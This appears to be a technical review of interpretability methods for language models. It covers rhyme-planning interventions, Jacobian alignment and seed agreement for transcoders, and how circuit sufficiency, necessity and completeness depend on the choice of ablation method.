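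The features that Jacopin suppressed and injected were also inactive at the effective position in all seven combinations. Suppressing a feature that is already off adds its decoder vector with the sign reversed and removes nothing from the computation. The intervention therefore showed how the original model responds when certain directions are added to its residual stream, but gave no evidence that the model uses those features on the prompt.

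Jacopin tested random features, which helped to explain the peak. In Gemma, all ten had their greatest effect on their own preferred word at the final token, as did nine of ten in Llama. A direction written just before the output has the fewest steps left in which to fade, so almost any feature would peak there. The size of the effect did depend on the feature, and no random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.003.

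A prompt that stops just before the rhyme might leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline and let the models write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B with the CLT used above, the injected word became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end was essentially unaffected. A typical line opened with "Around" and still ended with the poem's natural rhyme, "out".

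These failures could mean that the CLTs lack the right features, since Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic's researchers traced theirs back from a particular completion. To avoid this problem, Jacopin ran a test without a transcoder, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and so in the rhyme expected in the fourth. Replacing the entire residual stream at the newline with the stream from the other poem moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not rely on the newline to plan its rhyme, but Jacopin could not run the test on the other models.

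Other work suggests that this kind of planning varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes, without transcoders, in *Where's the Plan?* A linear classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the line in all three families. But when they swapped those activations for ones from another prompt, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The other models relied on the rhyme word itself throughout. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

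*What's the plan?* (2026) gives an example where feature activity matches the effects of steering. In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse autoencoder feature for words rhyming with "night" is active at the newline after a couplet's first line, and steering at that newline changes the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on newlines, and steering there does not change the rhyme.

Jacopin's models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the experiments don't contradict Anthropic's account of Haiku. That account is based on both the curve and the fact that the "rabbit" features were active at the newline where the intervention worked. Even in Haiku, though, Anthropic found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it examined.

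## What do Jacobian alignment and agreement between training runs show?

A perturbation test pushes a layer's input in a few chosen directions, whereas the layer's Jacobian describes its response to small pushes in every direction. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives at one input, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. A small push $\delta$ therefore changes the output by about $J\delta$. For the absolute-value layer in Olah's toy model, the Jacobian at $(1,1,1)$ is the identity matrix, because each output equals its own input and doesn't depend on the other two. At $(-1,1,1)$, the top-left entry becomes −1.

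An MLP is nonlinear, so its Jacobian varies with the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers usually have to recompute a ReLU network's Jacobian for every input, although similar inputs may share one.

### Why derivatives and not weights

It might seem simpler to compare a transcoder's weights with the MLP's. Olah objects that weights are not canonical, meaning that many different sets of weights give the same layer. Listing the neurons in another order changes nothing that the layer does, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer avoids both problems. If neuron $i$ reads the direction $e_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$,

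$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active on}\ x} d_i\, e_i^{T}$$

The order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum, and the doubling and halving cancel in each product. The sum also depends on which neurons are active together on each input, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Derivatives also constrain a substitute much more tightly than outputs do. In Gemma 3 4B, the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so an MLP's output on one token has 2,560 numbers and its Jacobian has about 6.6 million.

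However, comparing derivatives adds no information where two layers already agree on a continuous range of inputs. The alternative formula for $|x|$ that is exact between −1 and 1 also has the right slope everywhere in that range, so comparing derivatives there would not distinguish it from the original.

### Scoring the datapoint feature

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

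$$\text{alignment}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} J^{\mathrm{MLP}}_{ij}\, J^{\mathrm{T}}_{ij}}{\lVert J^{\mathrm{MLP}}\rVert\;\lVert J^{\mathrm{T}}\rVert}$$

Here $J^{\mathrm{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Researchers average the result over many inputs.

The datapoint feature $y = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$, which a sparsity penalty and a repeated input $p$ produced in Olah's experiment, gives exactly the right output at $p = (1,1,1)$. Its derivatives there are wrong:

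$$J^{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\mathrm{T}} = p\,p^{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first input raises only the first output of the true layer but all three outputs of the substitute. The two Jacobians share three nonzero entries, which gives an inner product of 3. Their norms are $\sqrt{3}$ and 3, so the alignment is $3/(3\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.58$.

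The score also drops at $(1,0,0)$, even though the full hand-made transcoder with rotated features again gives the right output. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$ depends on all three inputs, but the true neuron depends only on the first. If we treat the undefined slopes at zero as zero, the alignment is $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$.

A low score can also mean that a substitute is incomplete. Suppose a transcoder has learned only one of the three true neurons. At $p$, its Jacobian has a single 1 in the corner, and its alignment with the identity is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The datapoint feature gets the same score, although adding the other two neurons would raise the transcoder's score to 1. The cosine also ignores size, so a substitute whose derivatives are all half the correct size gets a perfect score.

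### Training a transcoder to match derivatives

Olah's remedy for the datapoint feature is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training objective, a method called Jacobian matching:

$$\lVert J^{\mathrm{MLP}} - J^{\mathrm{T}} \rVert^2$$

At $p$, the two matrices above differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. The datapoint feature still avoids the sparsity penalty on two active features every time $p$ occurs, but it now also incurs this penalty of 6 every time. Repeating $p$ more often increases both amounts in the same proportion, so repetition alone can no longer make the feature worthwhile.

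Computing millions of derivatives for every training token would be extremely expensive. A cheaper estimate uses random vectors. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then for any matrix $D$

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert Dv\rVert^2 = \lVert D\rVert^2$$

For the example, let $D$ be the difference between the two Jacobians and let each entry of $v$ be 1 or −1 at random. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give $\lVert Dv\rVert^2 = 12$ and the other six give 4. The average is $(2\times 12 + 6\times 4)/8 = 6$, which equals the sum of the squared entries of $D$. Training needs only $J^{\mathrm{MLP}}v$ and $J^{\mathrm{T}}v$, the two layers' responses to a small input change along $v$, not the full Jacobians.

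The extra term removed the datapoint feature in the toy model, but one difficulty Olah raises is that training can manipulate a transcoder's derivatives, a problem known as gradient masking in research on fooling image classifiers. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ has a slope of 10 at $x = 1$ but an activation of only 0.01, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on total activation. The tanh penalty helps because it comes closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

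The other difficulty is that a perfect match may be undesirable. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help to represent other features. When the feature activates, all ten neurons switch on, and the layer becomes sensitive to unrelated inputs. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value (the strength of one independent direction of response) for the feature and nine small ones for these side effects. If the large value is 3 and each small one is 1, a transcoder that captures the feature exactly has an alignment of only $3/\sqrt{9 + 9} \approx 0.71$. Forcing the alignment higher would make the transcoder model the side effects too.

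Olah's evidence that Jacobian matching works comes from a toy model. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* trains with Jacobians on language models and computes them efficiently enough to make this practical. But it trains the Jacobian between two sets of features to be sparse, rather than training a substitute's derivatives to match the original's.

### The first measurements on a language model

Jacobian alignment is a more developed measurement than agreement between training runs. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare transcoders with a new kind of substitute, the MOLT. Like a transcoder feature, each MOLT unit detects one direction in the residual stream. When active, the unit multiplies the stream by a matrix, whereas a feature adds a fixed vector. The paper introduced MOLTs because transcoders tend to break a computation into tiny special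 cases, such as a feature for "6 + 9 ends in 5".

On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders at the same L0, and the transcoders' alignment fell as they got larger. Ameisen and colleagues found the same trend with size when they perturbed that model's CLTs, so two different tests suggest that larger transcoders respond less like the original model.

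The advantage of MOLTs is harder to interpret. Each active transcoder feature adds one product $d\,e^{T}$ to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLT transforms had rank 32, so 50 of them could have a combined rank of 1,600. At equal L0, the MOLT can therefore match derivatives with a Jacobian of much higher rank. This flexibility may be a good reason to use MOLTs, but a closer match to the derivatives doesn't show that their active units correspond more closely to steps the model takes.

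### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which features a transcoder's alignment comes from. Their answer depends on what they call neuron features.

Their models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{gate}^{(i)}\cdot x, \quad u_i = W_{up}^{(i)}\cdot x$$

Strong activations can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of $u_i$. The strong positive ones respond mainly to the direction $W_{up}^{(i)} + W_{gate}^{(i)}$, and the strong negative ones to $W_{up}^{(i)} - W_{gate}^{(i)}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units. A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder have cosine similarities above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron's reading and writing directions, respectively. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional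 stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so matches this close don't happen by chance.

In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features in the second half of each model made up 4% to 31% of the transcoder's features, but 14% to 59% of the features active on a typical token. In seven of the 13, they were at least half of the active features. Neuron features fire on average more than ten times as often as the others. However, they are not exact copies of neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron.

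To find where the alignment comes from, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the transcoder's Jacobian from only some of its active features. On the same layer, Google's JumpReLU transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with all the features, about 0.3 with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features. Results on late layers were similar for all six Gemma 3 transcoders they tested, although the remaining features scored closer to 0.1 in those tests.

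With about 47 active features per token, the transcoder cannot reproduce an MLP's full Jacobian. A fairer comparison for its alignment of 0.3 than a perfect 1 is the best score that any matrix of the same rank could achieve. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated that score and found that keeping the same number of the strongest neurons achieves most of it. Those neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

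This fits their finding that neurons with a small correction achieve lower KL divergence than transcoders. We would also expect it if many transcoder features resembled Olah's datapoint feature, which has the right outputs but the wrong derivatives. But a feature can also score low because it is one of many correct pieces that are each too small to matter alone, or because it responds to something the model spreads across dozens of neurons.

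### What derivatives miss

Jacobian alignment covers only infinitely small changes, during which no feature switches on or off. Real interventions are larger. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this difference matters, using pairs of sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small Pythia language models. These autoencoders keep the $k$ most strongly activated features and set the rest to zero.

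Li zeroed one feature in the earlier layer and used derivatives to predict how the features at the next layer would change. Across five pairs, 74% to 89% of interventions changed which features were active, and the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change. The derivatives could not predict these switches. For one pair, the median prediction error was 74% of the size of the true change. When Li used the same derivatives but recalculated which features would be active, the error fell to 12%.

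The switches were partly artificial. Li fed the improved predictions back into the model to test how well they predicted its preference between two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". They did worse than the predictions that ignored switching, because the switching features implied a bigger change than the model made. An MLP responds smoothly to a change in its input, whereas a TopK or JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to a substantial activation when it crosses its threshold. Transcoders with these activation functions may therefore have the right derivatives on a prompt and still exaggerate the effect of an ablation.

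### Do two training runs find the same features?

The random seed determines a transcoder's initial weights. If two transcoders differ only in their seed, a feature that reflects something in the MLP should appear in both. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such pairs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

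| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Neuron features | Both | Activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

At every transcoder size, about nine in ten neuron features also appeared in the other training run. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared features, to roughly the number of units in the original MLP (20,480, counting each neuron twice). In the largest transcoder, 98% of the features had no counterpart in the other run, and these unmatched features accounted for 86% of activations.

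Many of the other features had hardly been trained. After 15,000 training steps, their encoders still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting vectors, compared with close to zero for neuron features. Initialization can also make runs agree. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders to neuron directions, 92% ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Two runs initialized to neuron directions would agree much more, regardless of what they learned in training.

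All these transcoders used TopK, and JumpReLU transcoders behaved very differently. Those with 262,000 features had about 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these are. The evidence about derivatives came from JumpReLU transcoders, while the evidence that few other features recur came mainly from TopK ones, so the two findings support each other less than they seem to. In JumpReLU transcoders, many features appear to be reproducible but contribute little to matching the MLP's derivatives.

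A feature can recur across training runs and still be unfaithful. Repeated data and the sparsity penalty produce Olah's datapoint feature, and both are the same in every run, so the feature would probably appear whatever the seed. Comparing runs can rule out features that depend on chance, but it can't detect a bias that all runs share.

### Different features, same space

Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean that features are arbitrary either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in 75% of the others, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.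 The researchers removed more unstable features to compensate for how rarely those fire.

But the unstable features as a group occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular features, and another run's features for that region include one that points equally along all three. Its cosine similarity with each of the first run's features is 0.58, below the usual cut-off of 0.7, so it counts as unmatched even though both runs found the same region.

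Agreement rates also depend heavily on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% for autoencoders with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93.3% for an autoencoder with 15 features and cites about 30% for large ones. An agreement rate therefore means little without the dictionary size and the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoders, which is a looser test than Shabalin and Piotrowski's requirement that encoders match too.

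Instability also affects attribution graphs. Li transferred graphs between autoencoders trained with different seeds and found that they lost much of their content, mostly in features just below the activation threshold.

### Features that neurons miss

The features that don't match a neuron include some of the most readable ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they found the unit in the first six layers that best detected it and checked whether the text that most strongly activated that unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The results depended heavily on the training recipe. In Qwen 3 4B, the share was 21.7% with one kind of TopK transcoder and 2.6% with another.

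Word pairs are also where we might expect datapoint features, because these combinations occur frequently. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the model itself represents these concepts.

One example suggests that such features can correspond to something in the MLP. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are important, but none is specific to the colour. One also responds to words like "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has two features that respond only to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder of one of these features, so the feature may represent what those neurons do together.

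An ablation experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had traced the model's addition to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in one transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream, of which 63 closely matched the neurons and 24 did not. Removing the contributions of the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing those of the 24 had no noticeable effect, which Shabalin and Piotrowski take as a sign that the 24 are artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter a lot when the 63 are also removed. Ablating each group separately would not show this.

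### Neurons and cross-layer features

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two small CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its decoder's total squared length that writes to later layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and the next three has a share of 0.75. Features with a higher share tended to have encoders that looked less like any neuron at the layer where they read, with a correlation between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Features that matched no neuron usually had a share above 0.8, while a group of neuron-like features in the late layers had about 0.5.

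These results suggest that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which would fit the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues found in their Boolean network. But a faithful CLT should also produce the correlation. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that copies one should write mostly to that layer. A feature that several layers compute together should write to all of them, and needn't match any single neuron. Training two CLTs and comparing weights cannot distinguish these explanations, but blocking the connection between the layers, as Lange and colleagues did, could.

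## What do sufficiency, necessity and completeness mean for a circuit?

Transcoders replace some of a model's parts, whereas circuit discovery, an older line of work, keeps the original parts and looks for the ones that carry out a particular task. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph, and researchers test it by ablation. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit itself.

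Both tests need a number for the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong answer, averaged over many prompts. Write $m(M)$ for the full model's score, $m(C)$ for the score when only circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M\setminus C)$ for the score when only $C$ is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score when everything is ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the two tests on the same scale:

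$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Remainder} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a sufficiency of 1 and a remainder of 0. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the fully ablated model's is 0.5. If the circuit alone gives a logit difference of 2.9, its sufficiency is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. If ablating the circuit reduces the full model's logit difference to 0.8, the remainder is (0.8 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.1.

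### Wang and colleagues' three criteria

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across such sentences, the logit for the correct name (here "Mary") is on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated name ("John"). The paper traces this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

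They proposed three criteria for such a circuit, with $F$ as the average logit difference.

- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. This is a test of sufficiency.
- *Completeness*: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small. The circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same parts.
- *Minimality*: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ for which also removing $v$ makes a large difference, so that $|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

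The 26 heads alone gave 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. Completeness was harder to establish. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else began copying the name. They added eight of these to the circuit.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested only a sample of the subsets of its circuit's 26 heads, because checking them all would take about 67 million comparisons. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search for high scores found subsets scoring up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. The circuit therefore lacks something that the model can use. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but the random subsets and whole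 classes were enough to show that it was incomplete.

Because sampling can miss the worst subsets, many later papers test circuit completeness by ablating the whole circuit at once. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this, and Makou and colleagues call the same test "necessity (completeness)". An attribution graph's completeness score is unrelated to both the subset test and the whole-circuit test.

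### A redundant pair

In an example model with three components, A and B can each produce the behaviour alone, and D does nothing. The behaviour score is 1 if A or B is intact and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Sufficiency | Remainder | Highest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B, D} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly sufficient, but ablating A changes nothing because B still works. Its incompleteness score is highest when $K$ is A itself, because removing A leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. The circuit {A, B} passes every test. The whole model, {A, B, D}, passes every test except minimality. Removing A has an effect once B is gone, and vice versa, but removing D never does.

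Ablating A or B alone doesn't change the output, so a method that ranks components by their individual effects would miss both and rank them the same as D.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues generalise this example by describing a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. An OR gate needs at least one of a component's inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. If each gate has two inputs, A and B, which contribute equally in the ADDER gate, the circuit {A} scores as follows.

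| Gate | Sufficiency of {A} | Remainder after ablating {A} |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A circuit needs only one input to an OR gate to pass the sufficiency test, so a search for the smallest circuit that maximises sufficiency will drop the gate's other inputs. A search for the smallest circuit that passes the necessity test will likewise keep only one input to each AND gate. Only a search that uses both tests will find all the inputs.

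The direction of the experiment also affects which inputs it finds. Most methods use noising, which starts with the model running on a normal prompt and replaces activations with ones from a corrupted prompt. Noising finds all the inputs to AND gates, because losing any one of them breaks the gate. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores normal activations. It finds all the inputs to OR gates, because restoring any one of them is enough to activate the gate. Both directions find the inputs to ADDER gates.

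Chen and colleagues run both a noising search and a denoising search and compare the edges they find. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. The comparison works only if the two searches use equally strict cut-offs, since otherwise some ADDER edges will look like AND or OR edges. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, whereas AND gates joined routes with different functions that were all needed.

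### When a backup hides the main component

In the GPT-2 circuit, the backup heads take over only after the name movers fail, which makes single ablations even more misleading. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched each group with activations from an alternative prompt. The effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, so the backups looked five times as important. They then repeated the experiment while holding randomly chosen later components at their normal values so those components couldn't compensate. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

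*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in the context of other ablations to find backups. It scores the rankings by AUC, the chance that a true backup is ranked above a head that isn't one, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking heads by single ablations gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, and the conditional ranking gave 0.94 to 0.97.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure necessity by "kill", one minus the remainder. A high kill score could also mean that the circuit contains general-purpose parts whose loss would damage any task. They therefore subtract the average damage that ablating the circuit does to other tasks, and call the result "net". On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative for three.

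They also found that a method tends to do well on the test that resembles its training. Their method learns which sets of heads do the most damage when ablated, while a competing method, MAttr, learns which heads can be kept while the rest are ablated. Across 15 combinations of model and task, MAttr had better sufficiency in eight, and their method had a better kill score in twelve. A published circuit may therefore do well on only one of the two tests.

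### What replaces an ablated component?

An ablated component still has to output something, and researchers have three main options.

- *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over a set of prompts.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another prompt, often one that changes the answer.

If a component writes 5 on every prompt and later components rely on that constant, zero ablation removes it and may break the model, but mean and resample ablation both put back 5 and change nothing. Another component might write +1 when the answer is the first name and −1 when it is the second. Its mean may be close to 0, which carries no information about which name is correct. Resampling could insert −1 when the right value is +1, which gives the rest of the model wrong information.

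The choice of ablation method can also decide which parts belong in a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needs it under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three discovery algorithms that used resampling, or an approximation to it, against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues ran every algorithm on edges and scored it against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

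Miller and colleagues also found that seven earlier circuit papers had each used a different procedure. On the GPT-2 circuit, ablating individual edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but under mean ablation it need not, because the mean activations already provide this.

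Some of the criteria's odd results also depend on the ablation method. Niels and Iván, two participants in an AI safety research programme, describe a model in which component A does the whole task while two other components always write +1 and −1, which cancel. Under zero ablation, the circuit of all three counts as minimal because removing either constant alone ruins the output, even though A alone is enough. Under mean or resample ablation, the constants would keep their values, so the circuit would no longer count as minimal.

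Zhang, Geng et al. (2026) later confirmed Miller and colleagues' warning in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They tested four circuits for the same GPT-2 task. Besides mean and resampling ablation, they used optimal ablation, which trains the replacement values to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
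| ACDC (removes edges one by one) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (ranks edges by gradients) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (learns which edges to keep) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's sufficiency is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resampling. Resampling favors the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits, because Zhang and colleagues used it to choose the sizes of those circuits. Still, a reader who saw only one column could easily pick the wrong circuit as the most faithful.

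The effect can be even larger in other models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by resampling from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of 0.00. Another, in Llama-3.2-1B, had an accuracy of 0.92.

### A circuit that does better than the model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B learns to label sentences from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They kept a set of heads and ablated the others only at the final position, so the test covers only the last stage of the computation.

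When Gao and Gao replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the circuit failed completely, but so did random heads, and so did keeping no heads. Those averages were so unlike the normal activations that the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. The test became informative with averages over similar prompts, or with values from one similar prompt. Even then, mixing prompts that used different pairs of labels changed the results by up to one unit of margin. Gao and Gao made this mistake in their first version.

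With resampling, a circuit of 79 heads had a margin of 0.27 when the labels were symbols and 0.67 when they were rare words, compared with 0.55 and 1.14 for the full model. The circuit therefore kept 49% of the model's margin for symbols and 59% for rare words. The normalised formula instead gives 59% for symbols and 51% for rare words, because it subtracts the fully ablated model's margin (about −0.14 for symbols and 0.19 for rare words) from both the circuit's and the full model's. The choice of formula alone changes which set of labels the circuit seems to explain better.

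Gao and Gao then added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words. The resulting 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total, did better than the whole model. The margins rose to about 1.44 and 2.40, a sufficiency of about 2.3 for both. Some of the model's heads suppress the most recent label, and the late heads outside the circuit also work against the correct answer on balance, so ablating them increases the margins.

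Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The result is good evidence that the 189 heads contain enough of what favours the right answer. But a sufficiency of 2.3 is further from 1 than the 79-head circuit's score, so the larger circuit is a worse description of what the full model does at that position. No single head was very important, since ablating the most important one lowered the margin by only 0.14.

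### Averages hide individual prompts

A circuit can match the model's average score without matching it on most prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit's score varied widely between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The overall score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, averaging first gives 2/2.5 = 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

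Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit made the same choice as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

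Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing computation by adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors is therefore a useful extra test of sufficiency, especially for anyone who wants the circuit to explain why the model fails.

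### CPR and CMD

Circuit size creates another problem, because larger circuits usually score better and researchers can choose the size that suits their method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), avoid this by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If $f(C_k)$ is the sufficiency of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges, their two summary measures are

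$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the sufficiency curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If sufficiency never goes above 1, the two add up to 1 and carry the same information. If it does, they can rank methods differently. For example, a method whose circuits score 1.3 at nearly every size has a CPR of about 1.3 and a CMD of about 0.3, while one whose circuits score 0.9 has about 0.9 and 0.1. The first method is therefore better by CPR but worse by CMD.

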